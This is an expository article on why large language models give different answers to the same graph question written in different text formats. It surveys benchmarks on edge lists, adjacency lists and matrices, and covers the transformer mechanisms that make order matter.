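# Format Invariance in Large Language Models: Why Models Trained on One Graph Format Fail on Others

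## What makes two prompts the same graph question?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Road maps, molecules, friendships and web links can all be described as graphs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text, so anyone asking one about a graph must first write the graph as text. There are many ways to do this. One prompt might list the edges as pairs, another might list each node's neighbours, and a third might give Python code that builds the graph. All three describe the same graph, so a question about it has the same correct answer in each.

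Format invariance means giving the same answer whichever of these equivalent texts the prompt contains. Ordinary graph software does this almost automatically, because it converts its input to an internal structure before it starts work. Language models are not guaranteed to do so, and *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on graph problems can make some of the differences between formats larger. Measuring format invariance requires a definition of "the same question", which has several parts.

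### One small graph, written five ways

An example graph has four nodes, numbered 1 to 4. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and node 4 is connected only to node 3. The edges have no direction, so an edge from 1 to 2 is also an edge from 2 to 1.

Four kinds of question recur in this research. Edge counting means finding the number of edges in the graph (here 4). The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it, so node 3 has degree 3. A shortest path is a route between two nodes that uses the fewest edges. The shortest path from node 1 to node 4 runs through node 3 and has length 2. Connectivity is whether any route exists between two nodes, or between every pair of them; in this graph one always does. A person can answer these questions easily with a pencil. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, an early and influential study of graphs as text, chose tasks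 at about this level because harder graph reasoning depends on them as intermediate steps.

An edge list names each edge as a pair of nodes:

```
(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4)
```

An adjacency list gives, for each node, all its neighbours:

```
node 1 is connected to (2, 3)
node 2 is connected to (1, 3)
node 3 is connected to (1, 2, 4)
node 4 is connected to (3)
```

An adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column per node. It has a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 where none does:

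```
0 1 1 0
1 0 1 0
1 1 0 1
0 0 1 0
```

JSON is a general-purpose text format for storing and exchanging data:

```
{"nodes": [1, 2, 3, 4],
 "edges": [[1, 2], [1, 3], [2, 3], [3, 4]],
 "directed": false}
```

And NetworkX is a Python library for working with graphs:

```
import networkx
edges = [(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4)]
graph = networkx.Graph(edges)
```

Names for these formats vary across papers. Fatemi and colleagues use "adjacency" for the list of edge pairs and "incident" for the adjacency list, and later papers such as *Lost-in-Distance* (2024) adopted these names. A reader comparing results across papers can easily mix up the two formats.

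We can also rewrite the graph by renaming its nodes. If we swap the names 1 and 4, the edge list becomes (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4). Nodes 2, 3 and 4 now form the triangle, and a single edge joins node 1 to it, but a drawing of the graph without numbers would look the same. Two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the nodes makes them identical.

This one drawing can be written as 4,608 different edge lists, even if the punctuation never changes. There are 4! = 24 ways to number the nodes 1 to 4, but swapping the numbers of the two triangle nodes without a tail leaves the set of edges unchanged. A symmetry like this is called an automorphism. ETSU's *Isomorphisms and Automorphisms*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general rule that the number of distinct labellings is n! divided by the number of automorphisms, which here is 24 / 2 = 12. For each of those 12 labelled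 graphs, the four edges can be listed in 4! = 24 orders, and each edge can have either endpoint first, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. The total is therefore 12 × 24 × 16 = 4,608.

The number of ways to write the same graph grows very quickly with its size. One sample prompt in *Lost in Serialization* has 19 nodes and 33 edges. Even with the labels held fixed, that graph has 33! × 2³³ possible edge lists, or about 7 × 10⁴⁶. No training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model that treats them all alike must have learned something more general than memorized examples.

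### Three things that can vary

Herbst and colleagues sort the differences between encodings into three components, which makes it possible to change one and watch what happens.

| Component | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Node labelling | The name or number of each node | The pattern of connections |
| Computational structure | The data structure (edge list, adjacency list, adjacency matrix) and the order of its entries | The names of the nodes and the set of edges |
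| Syntax | The surface text: plain prose, JSON, library code | The names, the edges, the data structure and, ideally, the order |

Swapping 1 and 4 changed the labelling. Converting the edge list to an adjacency list, or shuffling the edge list, changes the computational structure. Converting the plain edge list to JSON or NetworkX changes only the syntax, since the new versions still contain a list of pairs.

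The components are separated because they place different demands on a model. Relabelling does not change the amount of work, so counting the edges of the swapped graph takes exactly as many steps as before. Computational structure does change the amount of work, because the adjacency list puts all of node 3's neighbours on one line, whereas in a shuffled edge list a reader has to check every pair to find them all. So Herbst and colleagues expect lasting performance gaps between structures, but no systematic trend across labellings. A change of syntax should make no difference to an ideal reasoner, though a real model may have seen far more of one style than another. A drop in accuracy on shuffled edges is therefore weaker evidence of poor understanding than the same drop after a change of brackets.

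The boundaries in the table are not perfectly clear. After a relabelling, an experimenter can keep the edges in their original order or sort them again by number, which gives different strings. Herbst and colleagues sorted them again so that a shuffled order would not affect the test. Their syntax comparison also includes code for PyG, a library for neural networks on graphs. This code splits the edges into two parallel lists of endpoints and includes every edge in both directions. That is arguably a new data structure as well as a new syntax, so results for PyG are harder to interpret than results for JSON.

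### Invariance and equivariance

The mathematics of relabelling is compact. Call the adjacency matrix A. A permutation matrix P is a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and each column, and it encodes a renaming. The product PAPᵀ, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged, is the adjacency matrix of the renamed graph, with its rows and columns both rearranged in the same way. For the swap of 1 and 4 it is:

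```
0 0 1 0
0 0 1 1
1 1 0 1
0 1 1 0
```

A function f that gives one answer for the whole graph is invariant if

f(PAPᵀ) = f(A) for every P.

In words, renaming the nodes does not change the answer. The number of edges is invariant: it was 4 and is still 4.

For a function that gives one value per node, that would be the wrong demand. The degrees of nodes 1 to 4 were (2, 2, 3, 1), and after the swap they are (1, 2, 3, 2). They ought to change, by moving along with the names. Such a function is equivariant if

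f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A) for every P,

which means that renaming first and computing afterwards gives the same result as computing first and then renaming.

Graph neural networks, a family of models built for graph data, obey these rules regardless of training. In a simple example, every node starts with the number 1, and each node's number is then replaced by the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The result is (2, 2, 3, 1), the nodes' degrees. This step is equivariant because the order of the neighbours doesn't affect their sum and the same rule applies at every node, whatever its label. Adding up the four results gives 8, twice the number of edges, and this total is invariant. Real networks use learned functions instead of a simple sum, but the survey *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) shows that the argument still holds as long as the way of combining neighbours ignores their order. The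 general construction in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) relies on the same condition.

Language models work on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their core operation, attention, does not itself account for token order. It updates each token's representation with a weighted average over other tokens, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) explain in *Set-LLM* that order comes from positional encodings and causal masks. Nearly all models add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Most also use a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, and the mask alone carries enough information to reconstruct the whole order.

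Stripping out both would not solve the problem, because it would leave a bag of words. The edge lists (1, 2), (3, 4) and (1, 3), (2, 4) contain the same tokens but describe different graphs. A language model needs the order that shows which numbers share a bracket, and should ignore the rest, such as which bracket comes first. Nothing in the standard architecture separates the two kinds of order. The small graph's 4,608 edge lists are all different inputs to the model, so any agreement among its answers has to come from what it learned. A large enough network could approximate an invariant function, as Herbst and colleagues point out, but whether training produces one is an empirical question.

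### The question has to move with the graph

A prompt also contains a question, and questions often name nodes. Fatemi and colleagues write the set-up as A = f(g(G), q(Q)), where g turns the graph G into text, q phrases the question Q, f is the language model, and A is now the answer. The question can stay the same if g changes only the data structure or the syntax, but it has to change if g renames the nodes.

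When a graph's nodes are relabeled, the question and any nodes named in the answer must be relabeled the same way. Otherwise, a test will count correct answers as failures. For example, the answer to "Is there an edge between node 1 and node 2?" is yes for the original graph but no after labels 1 and 4 are swapped, so a model that switches from yes to no is right both times. The equivalent question for the relabeled graph is "Is there an edge between node 4 and node 2?" Similarly, the shortest path 1–3–4 becomes 4–3–1.

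The equivariance rule doesn't always work for questions with more than one right answer. In the original graph, nodes 1 and 2 are both correct answers to "Name a node of degree 2." Swapping their names gives back exactly the same graph, so the rule would require the answer both to stay the same and to change. No single node can do both, and only the full set {1, 2} satisfies the rule. For such questions, it is sensible to require a correct answer in every format, even if the answers differ.

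### Equal scores and equal answers

Most papers report accuracy in each format, but equal scores don't show that a model is invariant. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the graphs written as edge lists, then the same 100 with adjacency lists, and scores 80% both times. It may have missed the same 20 questions each time, or it may have missed a completely different 20, in which case it answered 40 of the 100 questions correctly in only one format.

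Work on multiple-choice tests provides a limit on how many questions a model can answer differently across versions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reordered the options of each question and counted how often the model's choice changed. With K versions of every question and an average accuracy of A, the share of questions with a changing answer cannot exceed K(1 − A), because a question whose answer changes must have at least one wrong answer among its K. For two versions at 80% accuracy, the maximum is 2 × 0.2, or 40%. The same reasoning applies to graph formats wherever a question has one right answer. With ten versions, a common number in relabelling tests, the formula gives 200%, so an accuracy of 80% sets no limit on that share.

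An answer can also change between formats without any change in correctness, as when a model counts 5 edges in one format and 6 in the other and both counts are wrong. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) therefore measures separately how many answers changed, how many went from right to wrong, and the net change in accuracy, in which losses and gains cancel. It also runs the unchanged prompt a second time, because a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes answer the same prompt differently. Without this control, some of that random variation would be mistaken for sensitivity to format.

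This cancelling happens in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. Overall accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro changed by 0.1 percentage points for Grok 4.20 without reasoning. But the chance of a correct answer on an individual question changed by 5.4 points on average, up or down, and in the worst-hit tenth of questions it fell by 21.4 points. Both per-question figures are corrected for sampling noise. An average can hide the damage from reformatting a graph in the same way, although reformatting is a different change from padding.

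Agreement alone also proves little, because a model that replies "4" to every edge-counting question is perfectly invariant but useless. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). Comparing two models therefore requires both accuracy and consistency, since a gap in consistency may be mostly a gap in skill.

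### Two kinds of training

The models in these experiments are initially base models, general systems with no special training on graph tasks. Some then become graph-trained models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make good example answers to the training questions more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

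Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used both in *G1*, and their G1 models are the main graph-trained models discussed below. They built a dataset called Erdős, with 50 kinds of graph task and 100,000 training questions, using pieces of real-world networks that had 5 to 35 nodes each. They began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on about 4,500 worked solutions that a larger model had written and a checker had passed, then used reinforcement learning. The reward for an edge count was 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. For answers that are sets, the reward was the overlap with the correct set, so naming 1 and 2 as the neighbours of node 3 in the small graph above, but leaving out 4, would receive two thirds. Where several answers could be right, as with shortest paths, a program checked whether the proposed one was valid.

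Every graph in Erdős is given as an edge list. Guo and colleagues chose one format for the whole dataset because earlier work had found no format consistently best. The rewards depend only on whether the model answers correctly from the edge list, so a model that counts the edges correctly gets the point even if it could not have counted them from an adjacency list.

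## How consistent are models that were never trained on graph tasks?

Base models' scores already vary with the graph format, so any drop in a graph-trained model's score has to be compared with that existing variation. Most of the evidence comes from prompting studies, which change only the text the model receives.

### Nine encodings and an early model

Fatemi and colleagues ran the earliest large comparison, which is now mainly of historical interest. They tested the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on six elementary tasks: checking whether an edge exists, finding a node's degree, counting nodes, counting edges, listing a node's neighbours, and checking for a cycle (a route that returns to its start without reusing an edge). They wrote each random graph in nine ways. Two used numbered nodes, one as an edge list and the other as an adjacency list. Six used people's names for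 nodes and sentences such as "James and Robert are friends" for edges. The ninth used letters and arrows. They also tried five styles of prompt, from the bare question to chain-of-thought prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate.

With the bare question, the model listed a node's neighbours correctly 53.8% of the time from an adjacency list, 19.8% from an edge list and 4.0% from the "friends" sentences. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since an adjacency list has the answer on one line that the model can copy. Edge-counting accuracy varied little across formats, from 10.2% to 15.0%.

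The paper reports that the choice of encoding can shift accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task. The 61.8-point gap comes from finding a node's degree with a chain-of-thought prompt that also tells the model to construct the graph first. The adjacency list scored 75.2% there, and the worst encoding, a social network of named people, scored 13.4%. The numbered edge list scored 66.8%, only 8.4 points below the adjacency list, while all seven encodings with names or letters scored between 13.4% and 17.6%. Most of that gap is therefore between encodings that number the nodes and encodings that use names or letters, and the choice between edge list and adjacency list accounts for little of it.

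*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) points out that the names and the sentences changed together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the difference. A later study, *GRAIN* (2026), compared naming schemes directly on shortest-path questions. Open models did much worse with random identifiers than with meaningful names or plain numbered ones. On real-world graphs, closed models did slightly worse with abstract names (v1, v2 and so on) than with meaningful ones. Relabelling alone can therefore change scores, though not in the same direction for every model.

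PaLM's low scores can also be misleading. Its best result on cycle checking was 82.0%, with the "friends" sentences, but a model that always answered yes would have done equally well because 81.96% of the graphs contained a cycle. An encoding can raise accuracy just by making the model give the more common answer more often.

### The same edge list in a different order

In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the numbered edge list throughout and changed only the order of the edges. Their main model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo.

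They compared a random order with four systematic ones. Breadth-first order starts at one node and works outwards level by level. Depth-first order follows one route as far as it goes before turning back. PageRank order begins with the edges of the most important nodes, scored by the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, and personalized PageRank favours nodes close to a chosen target. Accuracy, averaged over five prompt styles, was as follows (in %):

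| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first | PageRank | Personalized PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 78.36 | 89.43 | 85.21 | 83.79 | 82.50 |
| Cycle detection | 64.50 | 72.71 | 67.93 | 69.14 | 67.72 |
| Shortest path | 30.14 | 51.29 | 45.43 | 41.21 | 42.86 |
| Topological sort | 46.93 | 55.43 | 63.21 | 53.14 | 54.93 |
| Hamilton path | 31.50 | 42.86 | 52.43 | 37.64 | 37.93 |

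A topological sort arranges the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards, and a Hamilton path visits every node exactly once. Random order came last on all five tasks. (The improvements quoted in the paper are relative, so its "12.73%" for cycle detection is a gain of 8.21 points.)

Ge and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the tasks into local ones and global ones, which need a view of the whole graph. Breadth-first order worked best for connectivity and cycle detection, which they count as local, and depth-first order worked best for topological sort and Hamilton path, which they count as global. The division is not very convincing. Breadth-first order also worked best for shortest path, which is on their global list, and checking whether two distant nodes are connected is not a local task. A simpler reading is that an order helps when it resembles the search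 that solves the task. Depth-first search is a standard way to produce a topological sort, and a depth-first list of edges will often contain long stretches of a Hamilton path.

So the helpful orders may just give away part of the answer. To check, Ge and colleagues wrote shortest-path prompts with the edges arranged along the correct path. With a chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 78.57%, against 67.50% for breadth-first order. They also arranged the edges along the longest path between the two nodes, and accuracy was almost the same as with random order. They conclude that overlap with the answer is only part of the explanation, because even the order that follows the correct path stayed well short of 100%. But the longest-path order was also systematic and didn't help, so on this task a tidy order seems to have been useful only when it brought the relevant edges together.

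Order had a smaller effect on a sixth task, predicting the category of a paper in a citation network from the categories of its neighbours. PageRank order was best, beating random order by 2.7 to 10.7 points. Five smaller open models showed the same kind of pattern as GPT-3.5-turbo, but more weakly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably reduce the variation in scores between orders.

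These results show that shuffling the edges, as most earlier studies did, gives a lower measure of a model's ability than sorting them. The drop on shuffled edges is only weak evidence of misunderstanding.

### Seven formats and twelve models

In *GraphOmni*, Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025) varied the format and the prompt together, on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 241,726 questions about seven kinds of random graph, with 5 to 30 nodes each. It covers six tasks, nine prompt schemes and seven formats: the adjacency list, the edge list, a more compact variant of each (the "adjacency set" and "edge set"), the adjacency matrix, and two markup languages, GML and GraphML. The twelve models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0, several Llama and Qwen models, and o4-mini, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

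These are the best and worst formats on the smallest graphs (5 to 10 nodes), averaged over all models and prompts:

| Task | Best format | Accuracy | Worst format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first order | Adjacency list | 63.3% | GML | 47.5% |
| Connectivity | Adjacency set | 89.6% | Adjacency matrix | 80.9% |
| Cycle detection | GraphML | 76.1% | Adjacency list | 64.3% |
| Diameter | GraphML | 62.3% | Edge set | 54.5% |
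| Shortest path | Adjacency set | 76.6% | GraphML | 52.9% |
| Triangle counting | GraphML | 34.3% | Adjacency matrix | 27.6% |

In the breadth-first order task, the model must list the nodes in the order a breadth-first search would reach them. The diameter is the distance between the two nodes furthest apart.

No format is best for every task. GraphML is the best format for finding cycles and the worst for finding shortest paths, while the adjacency list is best for breadth-first order and worst for finding cycles. But across all six tasks and three graph sizes, the top format is always the adjacency list, the adjacency set or GraphML. The gaps between formats can also grow with graph size. For shortest paths on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, the adjacency set scores 65.8% and the matrix 28.2%.

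GraphML and the edge list both name the edges one pair at a time, so they differ mostly in syntax. But on small shortest-path problems, open models scored 58.0% with edge lists and 30.5% with GraphML, while closed models scored 91.6% and 84.1%. This is stronger evidence against format invariance than the poor results for matrices, because reading a path off a matrix takes extra work. However, scores for the adjacency list and its compact variant were within one point of each other on five of the six tasks at this size, so a change of syntax does not always lower scores.

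Stronger models were not always more consistent across formats. On the largest shortest-path problems, the accuracy gap between the adjacency set and the matrix was 48 points for closed models and 30 for open ones, partly because the open models had less accuracy to lose. On the smallest breadth-first problems, the prompt scheme affected open models more than the format did, shifting their average accuracy by up to 29 points, compared with up to 16 for format. Format had the larger effect on closed models, at up to 23 points, compared with up to 13 for the prompt scheme.

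The paper also reports gaps of up to 40 points for GPT-4o within a single task, but these are between combinations of format and prompt, so format alone does not account for them. Scoring may also contribute to some gaps. The marking program searches for set phrases such as "the number of triangles is", so it could reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If a format changes how a model words its replies, some of the difference would come from the marking rather than the reasoning.

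A narrower study, *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026), had partly similar results. It found that adjacency lists generally led to smaller errors than edge lists for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini, but less consistently for Llama-3.2-3B.

### The formats that models choose

If formats differ this much, a model might do better by rewriting the graph before answering. In *ReGraph*, Hadifar, Ochs and Van Ewijk (2025) looked at which format models choose. They gave each model graphs in GraphML and asked it to convert them into an edge list, an adjacency list or an ASCII layout.

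Most models chose one format much more often than the others. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B mostly chose adjacency lists, and Qwen models usually chose edge lists. But the best format depended on the task. In the same paper, edge lists worked well for counting edges, and adjacency lists were better for finding degrees. ASCII layouts, which the models rarely chose, gave the best results for preorder traversal, in which a model lists each node of a tree before the nodes below it.

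Hadifar and colleagues suggest that the preferences reflect whichever format was most common in each model's training data. That is plausible, but they did not test it. As they describe it, the experiment asked only for a conversion, with no graph question to answer afterwards. It therefore shows which format models use by default, but not that they would choose a poor format when given a particular task.

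In their conversion tests, nearly all the models converted edge lists to adjacency lists, and back, with near-perfect accuracy when told which format to produce. A model that can do this has evidently read both formats correctly. So when its answers still depend on which format it receives, the problem must often lie in how it uses the information after reading it.

### Reasoning models

The best evidence on whether newer models still have this problem comes from *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, GT Bench, presents 24 classical graph problems in four formats each: ordinary prose, a structured template with keywords and indentation, an adjacency matrix and an adjacency list. Three of the eight models tested (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives accuracy in % and the gap in percentage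 points.

| Model | Prose | Template | Matrix | Adjacency list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1 | 63.1 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 1.9 |
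| o3-mini | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 2.8 |

The two strongest models have small gaps, but so does the weakest, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B has the largest. Xu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity peaks in models of middling ability and shrinks in the strongest models without disappearing. The results for DeepSeek-R1 may not show that any sensitivity remains. Each model answered 10,000 questions, once each. If these were split evenly among the formats, with different problems in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.6 points between the best and worst of four equally good formats. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 1.9 points is barely larger, but o3-mini's gap of 2.8 points probably reflects a real difference.

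These averages also combine tasks that favour different formats, so opposite effects can cancel. For connectivity in sparse graphs, the average over all eight models ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. Prose tended to work best for sparse graphs, templates for trees, matrices for dense graphs and adjacency lists for finding paths. In GraphOmni, however, matrices never came first, and they came last in triangle counting at every size. The two benchmarks use different tasks and graphs, and a rule of thumb from one evidently can't be relied on in the other. When a prompt contained all four formats, GPT-4o scored 40.3%, lower than with any single format.

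Another 2026 benchmark, *PetriBench*, uses Petri nets, which are graphs with two kinds of node in which tokens move from place to place under fixed rules. Four models, two proprietary and two open-weight, received the same nets as a compact edge list, as JSON and as PNML, a standard XML format for Petri nets. On easy problems they averaged 60.7% with the edge list, 65.1% with JSON and 66.9% with PNML. On hard problems the averages were 29.9%, 36.0% and 36.5%. Scores were therefore 6 to 7 points lower with the compact edge list than with PNML, the most verbose format. Format had a fairly small effect on most kinds of question, but a much larger one on questions about the minimum number of steps.

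The best models now make so few errors on small, simple graphs that format can have little effect. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two best models answered 98.6% of classical problems correctly on graphs of size 10 when reasoning in text. If a model reached that score in each of two formats, at most 2.8% of its answers could differ between them. Format could have a larger effect on larger graphs, where models make more errors. In GraphOmni, o4-mini found the diameter in 98.9% of the smallest graphs but only 34.6% of the largest.

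The reasoning models named in these comparisons of graph formats, including o4-mini, all came out in the first half of 2025, and no such comparison seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. The newer models are more capable in general, so their performance probably varies less between formats, at least on easy graphs. We can only guess whether the same is true for harder graphs.

### What average accuracy leaves open

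Average scores limit how often a change of format can have altered the answer to a particular question, but the limits are often wide.

In the connectivity results of Ge and colleagues, accuracy was 89.43% with breadth-first order and 78.36% with random order. If both orders covered the same graphs, at least 11.07% of the questions were right in one order and wrong in the other. The share could be as high as 32.21% if no question was wrong in both. For DeepSeek-R1 on GT Bench, the same calculation with its best and worst formats gives a range from 1.9% to 36.9%, so its nearly equal scores are compatible with either near-perfect consistency or reversals on more than a third of the problems. Xu and colleagues show individual cases in which a model solves a problem in one format and fails on the identical problem in another, but these cases don't establish how common such reversals are.

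Some studies have measured agreement directly. Herbst and colleagues relabelled each graph ten times and recorded how much a model's answers to the same question varied. In logic, *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) compared models' answers to problems before and after rewording them in logically equivalent ways. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, depending on the model, which was about 20 points more than random variation in the models' output would explain. Average accuracy also fell by up to 20 points. These rates may not carry over to graph problems, but GT Bench already has every problem in four formats, so researchers could count how often the models' individual answers change between them.

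## Why can an equivalent format change the answer?

Some formats make a question harder for any reader, who must look at more of the text to find the answer. Other formats require no extra reading but still change the computation inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Both causes affect every language model, whether or not it was trained on graphs.

### How much work each format takes

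Herbst and colleagues use a graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges as their running example. Its best-connected node, node 5, has eight neighbours. An adjacency list puts all eight in one block. To find them in a shuffled edge list, a reader has to check all 33 pairs. In an adjacency matrix, the reader needs one row of 19 entries out of 361.

Breadth-first search and many other algorithms look up every node's neighbours once. In an adjacency list, each edge appears twice, once under each endpoint, so searching a graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges means reading 66 entries. With a shuffled edge list, the search checks all 33 pairs for each of the 19 nodes, which takes 19 × 33 = 627 inspections. Counting edges is easier with the edge list because each edge appears only once.

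| Job | Adjacency list | Shuffled edge list | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find node 5's neighbours | 8 entries | 33 pairs | 19 entries |
| Find every node's neighbours | 66 entries | 627 pairs | 361 entries |
| Count the edges | 66 entries, then halve | 33 pairs | 171 entries (one side of the diagonal) |

For a graph with n nodes and m edges, the amounts of work in the middle row are 2m, nm and n². Doubling both the nodes and the edges therefore doubles the work with an adjacency list and quadruples it with the other two formats.

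Sorting an edge list helps some nodes more than others. When the lower number comes first in each pair, seven of node 5's eight edges are next to each other, but node 12's three edges are 5th, 8th and 23rd in the list because its neighbours all have lower numbers. Only a model that reasons in writing before it answers can first turn a shuffled edge list into an adjacency list. It reads 33 pairs, writes 66 entries and reads those 66 back, which takes 165 steps instead of 627.

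These counts assume a reader who looks at one entry at a time. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones at once, so it doesn't need 33 steps to search 33 pairs. The counts are a rough guide to how many chances the model has to make a mistake.

Herbst and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had no graph training, on 100 graphs per task. The model listed a node's neighbours correctly 88% of the time from an adjacency list, 72% from a sorted edge list and 52% from a shuffled one. It counted edges correctly 78% of the time from the sorted edge list and 21% from the adjacency list.

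The matrix scored 32% on neighbours, lower than expected from the counts, probably in part because a plain matrix contains no node names. To find node 5's neighbours, a model has to count down to the fifth row, then along it to work out which node each 1 stands for. PyG code creates a similar problem. Its two lists of endpoints come one after the other, so the two ends of each edge in the example graph are 66 numbers apart. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this awkward lookup explains the low PyG scores, but they did not test that explanation separately.

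### Neighbours that are far apart in the text

A model's accuracy can depend on how far apart the relevant information is in the prompt, even when the amount of work stays the same. *Lost-in-Distance* tested this by giving a model the neighbours of two nodes from a random 1,000-node graph and asking it to count the ones they shared. The shared neighbours appeared at the beginning, middle or end of each node's list. The edges and the format did not change, but accuracy was up to six times lower when the shared neighbours were far apart.

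The models were GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, so the size of the drop says little about current models. The study also separated distance from a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which models make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt. It proposed the formula

F(p₁, p₂) = γ · G(p₁) · G(p₂) · H(d),

where F is accuracy when the two pieces of information are at positions p₁ and p₂, G is accuracy at retrieving a single piece from a given position, H is the effect of the distance d between them, and γ is a constant. In this account, a format can do harm either by putting an edge in a bad position or by separating two edges that the model needs to combine.

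### How a transformer comes to depend on order

A transformer has many layers, and attention works the same way in each. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i's new vector is the weighted average of the values, and none of these steps uses the tokens' positions.

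The causal mask makes the order of the edges matter because it hides later tokens from earlier ones. In the small graph's edge list, (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4), the model processes (1, 2) without access to (3, 4), but it can use all the other pairs when it processes (3, 4). If the list is reversed, (1, 2) comes last and the model can use all the other pairs to process it, but it processes (3, 4) without access to them. The last token of the prompt can draw on the whole list in either order, but the vectors it averages are different.

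The mask also gives early tokens more influence. Suppose there are three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the first token's vector is entirely token 1, the second's is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third's is a third of each. In the second layer, the third token averages these three vectors, so its own becomes 61% token 1, 28% token 2 and 11% token 3. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network with only attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

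Real models don't reach that extreme, partly because they also have residual connections, which add each token's old vector to its new one. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes these in the calculation. The mask, the residual connections and the positional encoding then have competing effects, which often produce a U-shaped curve, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the prompt. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the theory's predictions closely matched the measured influence of each position.

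Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no positional encoding, so only the mask could convey order. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, they report that these models performed about as well as standard ones. The researchers also recovered token positions from the models' internal vectors. They conjecture that the models can compute how many tokens precede each one.

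A common type of positional encoding is the rotary one. It splits each query and key into many two-number parts and rotates each part by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the gap between them. Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly, and as the gap grows, more of them fall out of step and stop adding to the score. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, worked out how much of the score survives on average across a gap of δ tokens:

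share retained ≈ 1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b

Here b is a constant that sets the range of rotation speeds. With b = 10,000, about 69% of the match between two tokens survives at a gap of 10 tokens, 44% at 100 and 19% at 1,000. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a real model. The formula assumes that the match is spread evenly over the fast and slow parts, and a trained model could lose less by relying more on the slow parts.

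Reordering the nodes cannot remove the problem completely. Node 5 in the 19-node graph has eight neighbours, so even with four on each side, at least one is four places away. If each node has a 100-token description, that gap is about 400 tokens. A graph's bandwidth is the smallest possible value, over all node orderings, of the longest gap between neighbours, and a node with many neighbours always makes it large.

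Loveland and colleagues then tested a real model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their prompts listed each node's category and neighbours, and the model had to name the most common category among one node's neighbours. At the same distance, the neighbours' labels received less attention when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so weak attention may have caused the errors, or something else may have caused both.

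They also added a bonus to the attention scores between nodes that are close in the graph. On graphs from Cora, a citation network, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.4%. But the bonus is calculated from the true distances in the graph, so it also helps the model find the neighbours. The gain therefore doesn't prove that distance in the text caused the original errors.

Vajda (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*. Vajda describes a standard language model as already working on a graph, but always a path in which each token is next to the one before it. A modified model with no overall order of nodes kept the same accuracy at finding information in a graph from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed in a standard model that had identical training but received the graph as ordinary text.

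### Length, tokens and familiarity

Three other explanations are plausible but remain mostly hypotheses.

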